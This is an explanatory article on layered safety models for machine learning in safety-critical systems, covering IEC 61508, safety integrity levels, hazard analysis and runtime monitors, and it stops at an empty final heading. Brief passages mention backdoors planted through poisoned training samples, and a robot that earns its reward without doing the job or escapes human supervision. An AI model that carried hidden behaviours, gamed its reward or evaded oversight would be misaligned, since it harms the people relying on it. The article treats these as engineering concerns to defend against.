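# Layered safety models for machine learning: joining system safety, ML safety and safety-critical software engineering in standards

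## Two engineering traditions and their vocabulary

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, or seriously damage property or the environment. For decades, engineers have built such systems, including flight controls, railway signals and radiotherapy machines, from hardware and hand-written software under strict standards. More recently they have begun to add machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. A layered safety model divides the work of making such a system safe among different specialists and sets out what each must provide to the others. In *Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), McDermid and Jia of the University of York proposed a model with system safety at the top, the safety of the learned model in the middle and safety-critical software engineering underneath, and argued that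 future standards should be based on it.

The proposal joins two traditions that developed separately. Safety engineers and machine learning researchers use different words for the same problem, and some terms they share refer to different problems in each field.

### Hazard, risk and the safety case

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes international standards for electrical technology. Its *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) is an introduction to IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. It gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, an interlock cuts power to the motor and applies a brake.

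Harm is injury to people or damage to their health; some definitions add damage to property and the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, here a blade still turning under an open cover. IEC 61508 defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm", and Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, complained that the standard explains neither "potential" nor "source". He suggested thinking of a hazard as a state in which most of the causes of an accident are already present and only one or two are missing. With the turning blade, the missing cause is a hand reaching in.

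Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is. A failed interlock could sever the operator's hand or only bruise it, and the operator may lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. No design brings risk to zero, so engineers try to reduce it below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given setting. Safety is then defined as freedom from unacceptable risk. Ladkin objected that this definition made German roads safe, since people kept driving on them while more than 5,000 people a year were dying there. His objection has force because the tolerable level comes from a social judgement that engineering cannot supply. The level also varies with the setting, and *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, gives the example of an aircraft that has one tolerable risk in commercial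 service and another in military service.

The analysis of the blade produces two kinds of safety requirement. Hazard analysis establishes what the protection must do: the brake must act before the cover opens more than 5 mm, and the blade must stop within one second. Risk assessment establishes how sure everyone must be that the protection will work, which IEC calls its safety integrity. That certainty depends on the whole chain of interlock, circuit, motor and brake. Designers then have to divide the one second among the parts, so if a switch takes 0.1 seconds to respond, the brake has 0.9 seconds to stop the blade.

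The safety case gathers all this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the blade, the top claim might be that an operator can clean it in a heated workshop without unacceptable risk. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the analysts found the significant hazards and that the blade stops in time, and evidence such as measured stopping times would support those claims. In a cold store where the brake responds more slowly, the argument would no longer hold, even though the machine is the same. Safety cases are common in healthcare and many other industries but, as McDermid and Jia acknowledge, not universal.

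### Functional safety and the ways it fails

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. The IEC illustrates this with an electric motor that might overheat. A thermal sensor that switches the motor off is an example of functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation may guard against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to inputs.

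Engineers in this field sort failures by cause. Random hardware failures come from wear and tear and occur at unpredictable times, as when a spring in the interlock switch breaks. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or software, and they appear whenever circumstances expose those mistakes. If the designer had typed 50 mm where the analysis called for 5 mm, every machine would have the same flaw from its first day.

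Random and systematic failures need different remedies. Ron Bell, a specialist at the UK Health and Safety Executive and a former chair of the IEC working group on functional safety, explained why duplication helps only with random failures. If two switches each stick once in a thousand uses, and do so independently, both stick together once in a million uses. But if both follow the same wrong specification, they go wrong at the same moment. Bell called systematic and common-cause failures the limiting factor on safety integrity. He also doubted the usual defence of building the second channel with different technology or in a different programming language, because most mistakes in software-based systems are in the specification, which both channels share.

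IEC 61508 also sorts failures by their effect, as *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains. A brake that comes on while the cover is shut counts as a safe failure, though a nuisance, while a blade that keeps turning under an open cover counts as a dangerous one. Only dangerous failures count towards the safety integrity level (SIL), the standard's main scale. The rates below, which Ladkin reproduces from the standard, apply to safety functions in frequent or continuous use. The last column converts them into years of continuous running.

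| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Running time per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The National Academies committee gives examples in which traffic lights might need SIL 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls SIL 4. Functions that seldom have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, have a separate scale based on the probability that they fail when needed. This probability is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at SIL 1, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at SIL 4. Ladkin credits Martyn Thomas with noticing that a function allowed to fail dangerously once in ten thousand hours falls below SIL 1. The standard therefore offers no guidance for it,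 even though achieving that rate can be critical and difficult.

These figures cover only random failures. According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the safety certification firm exida, the standards committees left systematic failures out of the failure-rate calculation because they reasoned that a design change could fix a systematic fault permanently. All software faults are systematic, so the standard assigns them no failure rate. Instead, its tables grade methods such as mathematical proof or coding rules as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended at each SIL. A SIL therefore sets both a numerical target and a required level of care in development, and only the second applies to software.

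### How engineers make a learned component

A learned component is a part of a system, such as the pedestrian detector in a car, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Developers collect camera images, and people label each one by whether it shows a pedestrian. The developers set some of the labelled images aside as a test set and train the detector on the rest.

The detector is a mathematical function that can have millions or billions of adjustable values, called parameters. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, write it as h_θ, where θ stands for the parameters, xᵢ for an image and uᵢ for its label. A loss function ℓ assigns a number to each mistake, and training searches for the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(h_θ(xᵢ), uᵢ) over the training images. The developers then freeze θ and run the detector on the test set. If it gets 50 of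 1,000 images wrong, its error rate is 5 percent.

Some error nearly always remains, and Delseny and colleagues trace it to separate causes. The chosen family of functions may contain none that matches reality. The training images are only a sample, so the function that fits them best may not fit the world best. The search can also stop at a setting of θ that is better than nearby settings but not the best overall. Even a perfect training score proves little about new images because, as the National Academies committee observes, the existing mathematical guarantees rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

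The blade's specification gives exact values, 5 mm and one second, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a pedestrian. That is the main reason for using machine learning in the detector. Developers can state part of the detector's specification in words, such as the labelling rules and a target error rate, but the rest is implicit in the examples. If the images include no one in a wheelchair, the specification in effect omits wheelchair users, and no document records the omission.

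The conditions of use are implicit in the same way. Many projects reuse data collected for another purpose, without clear limits on what it should contain. The National Academies committee adds that coverage is hard even to define for images. Each image consists of so many numbers that, compared pixel by pixel, every image is far from every other, so an engineer cannot simply check whether a new scene falls between two old ones.

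### When nothing has broken

The car's detector might report an empty road when a pedestrian is half hidden behind a large umbrella at dusk, even though the camera and processor work correctly and the software runs as written. This is a functional insufficiency, a hazardous shortfall in performance without any fault. The vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" and complements standards that focus on faults.

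The term "systematic fault" fits the missed pedestrian poorly, even though Bell's account of such faults includes systems that fail on "some particular combination of inputs", and an incomplete dataset resembles an incomplete specification. An engineer can usually trace a systematic fault to a wrong line of code or a missing requirement, correct it and treat it as resolved, which is why the committees left such faults out of the failure rate. A missed pedestrian can't be traced to a line of code. Adding more umbrellas to the training data will probably help, but retraining changes parameters throughout the model, and the next miss may involve something else.

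Reducing the error rate is worthwhile, but it is not the same as making a system safe. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on building products with machine learning, illustrates the difference with an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve can make even a thin-walled tank safe. For machine learning, *Safety* recommends treating every model as an unreliable component and designing the rest of the system to handle its mistakes.

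### Two communities that both say "AI safety"

System safety began, by the usual account, in US military projects of the 1940s. Computers increasingly took on safety functions during the 1980s, and Bell lists poor planning, inadequate safety requirements and evident doubts about staff competence among the early problems. These problems led to national guidelines and then to IEC 61508. The wider discipline has a strong record. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, which the National Academies committee equates to one person flying daily for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

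Machine learning researchers developed their own approach to safety, and McDermid and Jia treat the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, as its seminal work. The paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and its running example is a cleaning robot. The robot might cause damage on the way to its goal, earn the reward without doing the job, experiment dangerously, escape effective human supervision, or meet conditions that differ from those in its training.

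A safety engineer would recognise much of this. McDermid and Jia remark that avoiding damaging side effects amounts to avoiding hazards. When a system meets conditions that never appeared in its training data, such as flooded roads, researchers call the change "distributional shift", while work on assuring machine learning treats the ability to cope with it as "robustness".

The phrase "AI safety" also has another meaning. In *A tale of two research communities* (University of York, 2020), Francis Rhys Ward contrasted safety engineers with a group concerned about the long-term consequences of AI that surpasses human intelligence. This second group overlaps with the researchers McDermid and Jia had in mind, but it is narrower. Two people who both say they work on AI safety can therefore have very little in common.

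McDermid and Jia argued that the two communities lacked shared terms and a framework for working together. Both held regular "AI Safety" events, but each drew mostly its own people, so the two groups did not reach a shared understanding. They based this on their experience in a York research programme on autonomous systems and gave no attendance figures. Five years later the National Academies committee, after a much wider review, still found "minimal interaction" between the two fields and made the need to reconcile their methods, standards and cultures its leading finding. The committee's conclusions also rest on expert judgement rather than measurement.

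The two traditions do sometimes work together. Delseny and colleagues formed a working group of certification specialists and data scientists, with members from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway company SNCF. They still had to include a note about the word "error", which means a cause of failure to a dependability engineer but, in machine learning theory, a distance between the function a system has learned and the one it should have learned.

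Shared terms would not remove the differences in practice. McDermid and Jia compare a safety target of one unsafe failure in 10 million operating hours with the few percent of wrong outputs that often satisfy machine learning developers. The National Academies committee makes a starker comparison, between a 5 percent error rate on a well-known image benchmark and a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, the lower edge of the SIL 4 band. The units also differ, because the failure rate is per hour and the error rate is per image. The table lists the other main mismatches.

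| Misfit | Safety engineering | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Engineers write requirements first and check the product against them | Much of the requirement is implicit in labelled examples |
| Error rates | Targets go down to 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour | Developers often accept errors in a few percent of outputs |
| Graded rigour | Each SIL brings its own list of recommended techniques | Several techniques may serve one purpose, with no obvious ranking by risk reduction |
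| Code-based testing | Tests must exercise the statements and branches of the program | Behaviour depends on the parameters, which code coverage does not measure |
| Pace of change | Standards move slowly: the second edition of IEC 61508 came about a decade after the first | New training data can bring a new build every day |

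## The three-layer model and what passes between its layers

In McDermid and Jia's model, each layer is a body of engineering work. Safety requirements pass down from the top, and evidence that developers have met them passes back up into the safety case.

### The layers and their owners

At the system layer, safety engineers work with experts in the application, such as doctors for a medical system. They identify hazards, estimate the risks and write derived safety requirements (DSRs). A DSR applies to a component because hazard analysis showed that the component can cause or prevent a hazard. According to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), DSRs typically call for extra functions to control a known failure, for redundant or diverse parts, or for a certain level of integrity in a critical component.

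The DSRs depend on where the system will work, so a developer cannot determine them from knowledge of the system alone. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that could serve in a care home or a factory. In the care home it moves among frail people, so it must limit the force of its contact with them. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

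The ML layer covers the learned component. Developers collect data, train the model and verify it, guided by the DSRs. They must also show that their work has certain desirable properties, the ML lifecycle desiderata, which a later section describes. The layer also includes "model alignment", meaning that the model behaves as its designers intended and so avoids the hazards. McDermid and Jia adapted the term from AI safety research. They left open whether all the problems listed by those researchers can be mapped onto the desiderata, and called this perhaps one of the most important remaining questions.

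At the software layer, software safety specialists are responsible for the code. They set coding standards, which ban error-prone language features, and use static analysis, in which a tool examines a program without running it. McDermid and Jia cover only these two practices for brevity, but say that testing and mathematical specification methods are also relevant.

| Layer | Main tasks | Who does them | What they receive | What they deliver |
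|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Hazard analysis, DSRs, safety case | Safety engineers and experts in the application | Evidence from the ML and software layers | DSRs, and the finished safety case |
| ML | Alignment with design intent, data and training, verification | ML developers, together with safety engineers | DSRs, coding standards and analysis results | The trained model, with evidence that it meets the DSRs and desiderata |
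| Software | Coding standards, static analysis | Software safety specialists | Code written for the learned component | Coding standards, and evidence that the code is sound |

### Following one requirement

McDermid and Jia illustrate the model with software that recommends drug doses for sepsis patients, but a car's pedestrian detector can show the same flow. Suppose hazard analysis finds that the car might fail to brake for someone in its path. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to serve as a DSR. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that engineers would have to define what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. The DSR might require the detector to report anyone within 60 metres who is at least half visible, and never to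 miss the same person in more than three consecutive images (these figures are invented).

Burton expresses such a requirement as a contract:

for every input i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here M(i) is the output of the ML system, A is the set of assumptions about the conditions of use, and G is the guarantee. In the example, i would be a short run of images, A would cover the person's distance and visibility, and G would be that the detector never misses that person more than three times in a row. Nobody can check every possible input, so Burton replaces "every" with a probability. Among the inputs that satisfy A, weighted by how often each occurs, the share that also satisfies G must reach an agreed threshold. Those weights are never fully known for a busy road, so any failure rate is an approximation.

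Under the DSR, developers at the ML layer need many images of half-hidden people at distances up to 60 metres. They may also change the loss function so that it penalises several misses in a row more than the same number of scattered misses. At the software layer, specialists check the code for defects such as reading past the end of a list or dividing by zero. Such a defect in the test program could cause it to miscount the misses and report a pass. McDermid and Jia point out that even a defect that isn't dangerous in itself can undermine the results of other tests.

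Evidence passes in the opposite direction. The software specialists supply an analysis log with no errors outstanding, which gives the ML developers more reason to trust their test results. The developers pass those results up, along with a record of how they collected the data and trained the detector. Safety engineers then use both sets of evidence to support the claim that the car brakes for pedestrians. How much evidence is enough is still a matter of judgement.

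In addition to the requirement on the system's behaviour, McDermid and Jia set one for the work done at each layer. Analysts must identify the hazards and their causes accurately, ML developers must meet the desiderata and the safety constraints, and programmers must avoid defects that could cause unintended behaviour. The requirement on the analysts is the weak point, because the evidence that they have met it comes from their own layer. In their example, McDermid and Jia assume that the analysts have met it.

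### When the trained model fails a check

This top-down order suits a project whose hazard analysis is complete before training begins. ML developers often rebuild a model daily as new data arrives, so McDermid and Jia include a loop between the system and ML layers. Their own example started in this loop, with a dosing model they rebuilt from earlier research. They found that it recommended dangerous dose changes far more often than doctors did, and only then wrote explicit DSRs and retrained it.

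Suppose tests show the car's detector losing people for six images in a row at dusk. If the DSR covered dusk, the developers have not met it and should look for the cause in the data or the training. If nobody had thought about dusk, the DSR was incomplete and the safety engineers have to extend the hazard analysis. They can also change the system around the detector, for example by making the car drive more slowly at dusk. Burton expects that, for many applications, engineers will reach a convincing safety argument only by narrowing what they require of the ML system, including the situations in which it operates.

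McDermid and Jia draw the loop only between the top two layers. But a new loss function also requires new code, so in practice the software specialists would have to repeat their analysis too.

### Why machine learning sits in the middle

McDermid and Jia call their model an "AI sandwich", with safety work above and below the machine learning. Hazards belong to the whole system, so the developers of a learned component need the system safety engineers above them to identify which of its errors are dangerous. They also need the software engineers below them, because a learned model is a program and defects in its code can undo the benefits of good data. McDermid and Jia wanted to show that machine learning requires new methods but does not make established safety and software engineering obsolete.

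The top layer can still lack detail. Customers often ask for something like "better than a human driver", which engineers struggle to turn into component requirements. McDermid and Jia consider DSRs easier to translate in at least some cases, because a DSR starts from a particular hazard. Their diagram also concentrates on the learned component. A car has conventional software for functions such as controlling the brakes, and hazard analysis produces DSRs for that software too, but the three-layer model does not show how those DSRs reach the programmers who must meet them.

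### Other ways to divide the problem

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network for safety engineers, divides the product rather than the work into three levels. A computation turns an input into an output, such as a planned route for a car. The autonomy architecture connects computations to the rest of the car, for instance by checking the sensors and rejecting a senseless route. The platform is the complete car, and its objectives cover what the car should do and how it may affect its surroundings.

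York's ML and software layers both fall within the computation level of the Safety Critical Systems Club's scheme. The main benefit of the Club's division is its separate architecture level, where engineers plan for a broken sensor, a scene unlike the training data, or an output that cannot be right. McDermid and Jia rely on architecture to reconcile the error rates of learned components with the much stricter targets for systems, but they do not list it among the elements of any layer. Architecture fits best in their system layer. The Club acknowledges that its scheme is better justified in theory than in practice, and its working group found no obvious comparable framework to support the choice of the architecture level.

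Burton instead follows the chain of events that leads to an accident. Gaps in the training data might leave a detector with a functional insufficiency, which makes it give wrong outputs for some inputs. A later processing step may catch the error, perhaps with a plausibility check, and an unsafe action becomes possible only if that step fails. Engineers can intervene during design, by removing causes, or during operation, by stopping errors from spreading. A project manager could use the three-layer model to decide who should make an improvement, and Burton's chain to see which accidents it might prevent. Burton leaves faults in the underlying software and hardware to existing functional safety standards, so his chain has no counterpart to York's software layer.

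The York group has also revised its own division into layers. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, including Jia, 2024) describes five processes. One covers the whole autonomous system and another covers its learned components. Between these are two analyses, one to find errors in the system's picture of its surroundings and one to find decisions that would be dangerous even if that picture were perfect. The fifth process deals with social and ethical acceptability. The revision connects system safety to machine learning in more detail, but it no longer gives software a separate layer, because the group uses conventional processes for conventional components.

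### Layers of work and layers of defence

Engineers also use the word "layer" for the parts of a running system that catch one another's failures. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend this kind of layering because they doubt that anyone can yet understand a learned component well enough to rule out dangerous faults. They would add runtime monitors, called guards, that check the component's behaviour and can override it. A guard may itself use machine learning, with a simpler guard checking it, and so on until the last guard is conventional software that engineers know how to assure.

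Nuclear power stations already have defences of this kind. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in to keep it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it if it leaves them. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target, but the limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rarer. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the idea to a car approaching a cardboard box. The main driving system recognises the box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system cannot identify the box and would brake hard at the last moment. A safety system between the two could not identify it either, but would detect it early enough to change lanes.

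York's three layers do not back each other up the way layered defences do. Layered defences are often pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which an accident happens only when the holes line up. For example, a working emergency brake can make up for a failure of the main driving system. In York's model, careful coding does not make up for a hazard that analysts overlooked, and a coding defect can invalidate the tests that ML developers rely on.

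Engineers can multiply the failure rates of two guards, such as the two interlock switches, only if the guards fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that no feasible test can establish this independence, because some scenes are hard for every detector. Multiplying failure rates is meaningless for layers of work, such as hazard analysis and coding, because they are not separate attempts to stop the same accident.

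A single car needs both kinds of layering, and each of its defences needs engineering work of its own:

| Part of the running car | System layer | ML layer | Software layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main driving system | Decide which of its errors are dangerous | Collect data, train and verify | Check the code for its model |
| Intermediate safety system | Decide how early it must act | Train separately, to reduce shared mistakes | Check the code for its model |
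| Conventional emergency brake | Decide when it must brake and how hard | None | Check the braking code |

A guard that relies on the same perception as the main system will approve a path through a pedestrian the detector has missed. Bloomfield and Rushby compare seven arrangements, ranging from an unguarded AI system to one with diverse perception and a conventional backup. They consider strong assurance possible only for the three that include a conventional backup. Such a backup works well for a drone that must stay inside a fixed area, because ordinary navigation equipment can check its position. In a car, a simple backup misses some hazards and can brake needlessly. The choice between these arrangements belongs at the system layer because it determines how much the learned component has to achieve by itself.

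### Where the model stops

McDermid and Jia accept that a complete approach must deal with adversarial attack, in which someone deliberately makes a learned component fail, but they leave it out of their paper. Attackers can interfere at several layers. The Safety Critical Systems Club notes that a few malicious training samples can plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and that a ready-made model from another supplier may already contain one. Developers could add countermeasures, such as checking where their data came from, without adding a layer. The hazard analysis would have to change more, because failure rates describe how often dangerous inputs arise by chance. A detector that fails on one scene in a million offers little protection against a person who can recreate that scene at will. In 2024, McDermid and colleagues still listed cybersecurity among the issues to consider.

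Hardware has no layer either. Existing standards cover much of it, but learned components add some difficulties. Developers may train a model on one type of processor and run it on another with a different numerical precision, and graphics processors can give varying results even when the algorithm contains no random steps. Tests on the development machine may therefore not reflect how the model behaves in the car. The bottom layer could cover these problems if its scope grew from software to the whole computing platform. York's later process for learned components includes a deployment stage in which developers show that their earlier results hold on the physical hardware.

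Human operators fit more naturally in the system layer, where analysts can study how a person and a machine divide a task. McDermid and colleagues warn that a car that shares control with its driver may be riskier than one with more autonomy, because people find it hard to supervise automation and take over from it. But human behaviour can change the data that a learned component receives. The Safety Critical Systems Club imagines a diagnostic system that reads doctors' notes. If the doctors learn that the word "unusual" strongly affects its decisions, they may start to write differently, and the notes will no longer resemble the training data. A requirement about operators may therefore have to apply to the ML layer too.

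Organisations are harder to place in the model. The Safety Critical Systems Club leaves staff competence and similar matters to company management, and its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) keeps that exclusion. The University of York's *New approach to managing the safety of automated driving systems* describes a broader scheme that McDermid has worked on with Simon Burton. The scheme has separate perspectives for technical and human factors, for management and operations, and for governance and regulation. Fraunhofer IKS's *Closing the gaps* treats these perspectives as layers and cites an analysis of fatal accidents as confirmation that interactions between them can raise or lower the remaining risk.

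Management and regulation need layers of their own, with people who have the authority to act, because widening the system layer would not be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby blame many system failures on analysts who draw the system boundary too narrowly. They cite researchers who took a broader view of a prescription-monitoring system and of face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised social hazards. Analysts at the system layer can evidently discover organisational hazards, but they have less power to control them. A safety engineer can put a DSR on a detector but not on a regulator or a board of directors.

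McDermid and Jia also write that the generality of their model across ML techniques "remains an open issue". Their example uses reinforcement learning, so they could build the safety constraint into training by adding a penalty for dangerous behaviour. In unsupervised learning, where a program looks for patterns in unlabelled data, developers may find no convenient place for such a penalty. McDermid and Jia suggest a separate runtime monitor for these cases, but concede that engineers cannot always define one easily. Similarly, Burton developed his chain for supervised learning and expects, without demonstrating it, that the principles will carry over to reinforcement learning.

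Adding a monitor would not change the three layers, because the safety engineers would assign the DSR to a different component. But if developers could not build the constraint into training and the monitor had no independent information about the world, safety engineers could still write the DSR, but nobody would have an established way to meet it.

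## The system layer: from hazards to requirements and failure targets

Safety engineers can write the DSR for a car's pedestrian detector only after several earlier steps. McDermid and colleagues call their process for the whole autonomous system SACE, and engineers repeat it as the design matures. Together with the usual division of failure budgets, it gives the system layer roughly this order of work:

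1. Define the operating domain. Engineers list the roads, speeds, weather and light in which the car should work, and specify how it can safely enter and leave those conditions.
2. Find the hazards. A busy road produces too many situations for a single list, so analysts take one scenario at a time, such as turning across a pedestrian crossing.
3. Trace the causes. For each hazard, analysts look for possible errors in sensing, in interpreting the scene and in deciding what to do.
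4. Write the DSRs. The team first describes how the whole car will stay safe, both in normal driving and in a sudden rainstorm or after a sensor failure. The requirements on components follow from that description.
5. Allot failure budgets. Each hazard has a tolerable rate, and engineers divide it among the components that can cause the hazard.
6. Choose the architecture. Engineers decide which components need a second channel, a monitor or a backup.

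The last two steps depend on each other, since two detectors together may meet a budget that one could not. In SACE, engineers also work upwards from the components. They ask what would happen if the detector mistook a person for a road sign, and may return to the fourth step depending on the answer. They must also plan for the car straying outside its operating domain when there is no driver to take over.

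The requirements and failure targets depend on a complete list of hazards, and usually the people who wrote the list also vouch for it. The National Academies committee suggests having several teams develop the requirements independently and treating close agreement as a sign that they are valid. Agreement doesn't prove validity, because teams with similar training may overlook the same hazard.

### Guidewords and control structures

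A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a method from the chemical industry. Analysts apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow in a design to identify possible deviations, then ask what could cause each deviation and what harm might follow. Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) adapts the method to software, where the flows are messages. The table applies the five SHARD guidewords listed in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) to the messages the pedestrian detector sends to the rest of the car.

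| Guideword | Possible deviation |
|---|---|
| Omission | The detector reports nobody although someone is in the road |
| Commission | The detector reports a person where there is only a shadow, and the car brakes hard |
| Early | The report arrives before the matching radar reading, and the car pairs it with an older one |
| Late | The report arrives when the car can no longer stop in time |
| Value | The detector places a person at 60 metres who is really at 20 |

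Fenn and colleagues warn that analysts may need additional guidewords for machine learning, but leave others to develop them. McDermid and colleagues describe a modified HAZOP for perception that covers deviations caused by sensor limits, conditions around the car and the behaviour of learned models. A detector whose reports flicker from one image to the next would be an example of the last.

Nancy Leveson, the safety researcher behind the gas tank example, has a deeper objection to these methods. She argues that analysts who split a system into parts and ask how each can fail will miss the many accidents caused by interactions between parts that all work as specified. Suppose a car's detector drops people from its list once a parked van hides them, and its route planner treats any space without a listed object as free. Both specifications allow this. The car speeds up just as someone steps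 out from behind the van, even though no component has failed.

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts begin with the accidents they want to prevent, then draw the system as a set of controllers, with the commands each controller issues and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon or continue it too long. In the example, "accelerate" is dangerous when a person may be hidden. Analysts then ask why the planner would still give that command, and find that its feedback does not distinguish an empty space from a hidden one.

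Defenders of guidewords can reply that HAZOP and SHARD examine the flows between parts as well as the parts themselves. Applying "omission" to the detector's message would lead analysts to consider the case of the hidden person. STPA also divides the system into parts, namely controllers and feedback paths, and its users can miss whatever their diagram leaves out. Fenn and colleagues consider the two approaches similar because both look for deviations from expected performance, although they credit Leveson's approach with a broader view of the system in its environment.

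The reply holds only if the analysts trace the effect of the missing report into the planner. They may well stop earlier, because the detector's specification permits the omission. STPA makes the interaction harder to overlook, since its users start from the dangerous command. Burton and McDermid, writing for Fraunhofer IKS, link the uncertainty in assuring automated driving to complexity that emerges from the system and its surroundings. This supports Leveson's diagnosis but does not settle which method to use. A team can use STPA for the decisions and guidewords for the perception that feeds them. Neither method estimates how many hazards remain undiscovered.

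### The semantic gap and its companions

Both methods assume that someone can state what the car should do. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines the "semantic gap" as the difference between what people intend a system to do, which is partly implicit and ambiguous, and the explicit specification engineers build it from. All complex systems have this gap, but the paper identifies three causes that widen it for autonomous ones.

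Three things make an automated car difficult to specify. First, a city street contains people and vehicles of many kinds, and it will keep changing as new forms of transport appear and people adapt to automated cars. Second, the car needs several types of sensor and complex algorithms to cope with the street. Third, decisions move from people to the machine. A specification for a human-driven car can leave a great deal to the driver, including ethical judgement and the interpretation of traffic law. Without a driver, the specification has to cover those matters as well, even in situations where no completely safe action exists.

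Developers can use machine learning to train a function that they can't specify. According to Burton and colleagues, this only moves the difficulty from writing the specification to showing that the learned behaviour matches the intention. They describe a detector that gives an 83 percent probability that an object is a pedestrian. In the next image, which looks the same to a human, the probability falls to 26 percent, and the detector favours a road sign at 67 percent. Before engineers can judge whether this is acceptable, someone has to decide how much variation between images the car can tolerate.

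The same three causes produce two further gaps. A responsibility gap arises when people contributed to an accident but had too little control over it to deserve moral blame. The developers did not choose for the detector to miss a particular person, and a passenger could not have prevented the miss. A liability gap arises when no manufacturer, operator or user is legally bound to pay for the harm, so the victim bears the loss. To narrow the responsibility gap, Burton and colleagues recommend using "reflective equilibrium" during design. In this philosophical method, people adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two agree. For the liability gap, Burton and colleagues propose "tech neutrality", under which the law would not create perverse incentives for or against adopting a technology.

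A written DSR can narrow the responsibility gap as well as the semantic gap. If engineers decide that the detector is allowed to miss a person in three consecutive images, a named team can be asked to defend that choice. If no one decides, the limit is whatever results from training. The responsibility gap has since reappeared with software agents that act for their users. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) describes a "proxy gap", in which users neither fully understand how the agent produces its output nor fully control the result, and notes that analyses of the problem are still scarce.

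### Making "detect pedestrians" testable

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, start from the requirement "Detect pedestrians reliably" and rewrite it in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities may change over time:

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

G stands for "always" and F[0, 0.1] for "at some point within the next 0.1 seconds". So whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. A tester can measure every term and decide whether a drive meets the requirement.

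The numbers should come from the hazard analysis. Suppose a car brakes at 7 m/s² and 0.6 seconds pass between a person coming into range and the brakes taking hold. At 50 km/h the car stops in about 22 metres, so a range of 30 metres leaves a margin. At 70 km/h it needs about 39 metres, so it could fully meet the same requirement and still hit the person. The DSR is therefore valid only for an operating domain with a suitable speed limit.

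The confidence threshold also needs care, because a detector may not be right 80 percent of the time when its score is 0.8. The National Academies committee therefore wants developers to calibrate these scores so that answers given with probability p are correct with frequency p.

Yang and Wang also turned a requirement of this kind into a small program that monitors a detector as it runs. In a driving simulator, the detector had to keep its confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of the images while a pedestrian was within a 30-metre cone ahead. In 100 difficult runs, with rain, fog, glare and people half hidden by street furniture, the detector broke this rule 31 times without any internal sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 consecutive images, and the monitor reacted because the detector had lost someone it had been tracking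 at close range.

In the two cases the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest an extra rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". A simulator can check this rule because it contains the true identity of every object. A car on the road lacks that information, so the rule works as a test criterion but not as a runtime monitor. For the same reason, the monitor succeeded with glare only because the detector had already found the pedestrian. If the detector had never found the person, the monitor would have had no lost track to detect.

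The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6 percent at 95 percent confidence, or about one needless intervention in 28 runs. Their result supports the idea in simulation, but the sample is far too small to support a failure rate for a real car.

### From a failure budget to a model metric

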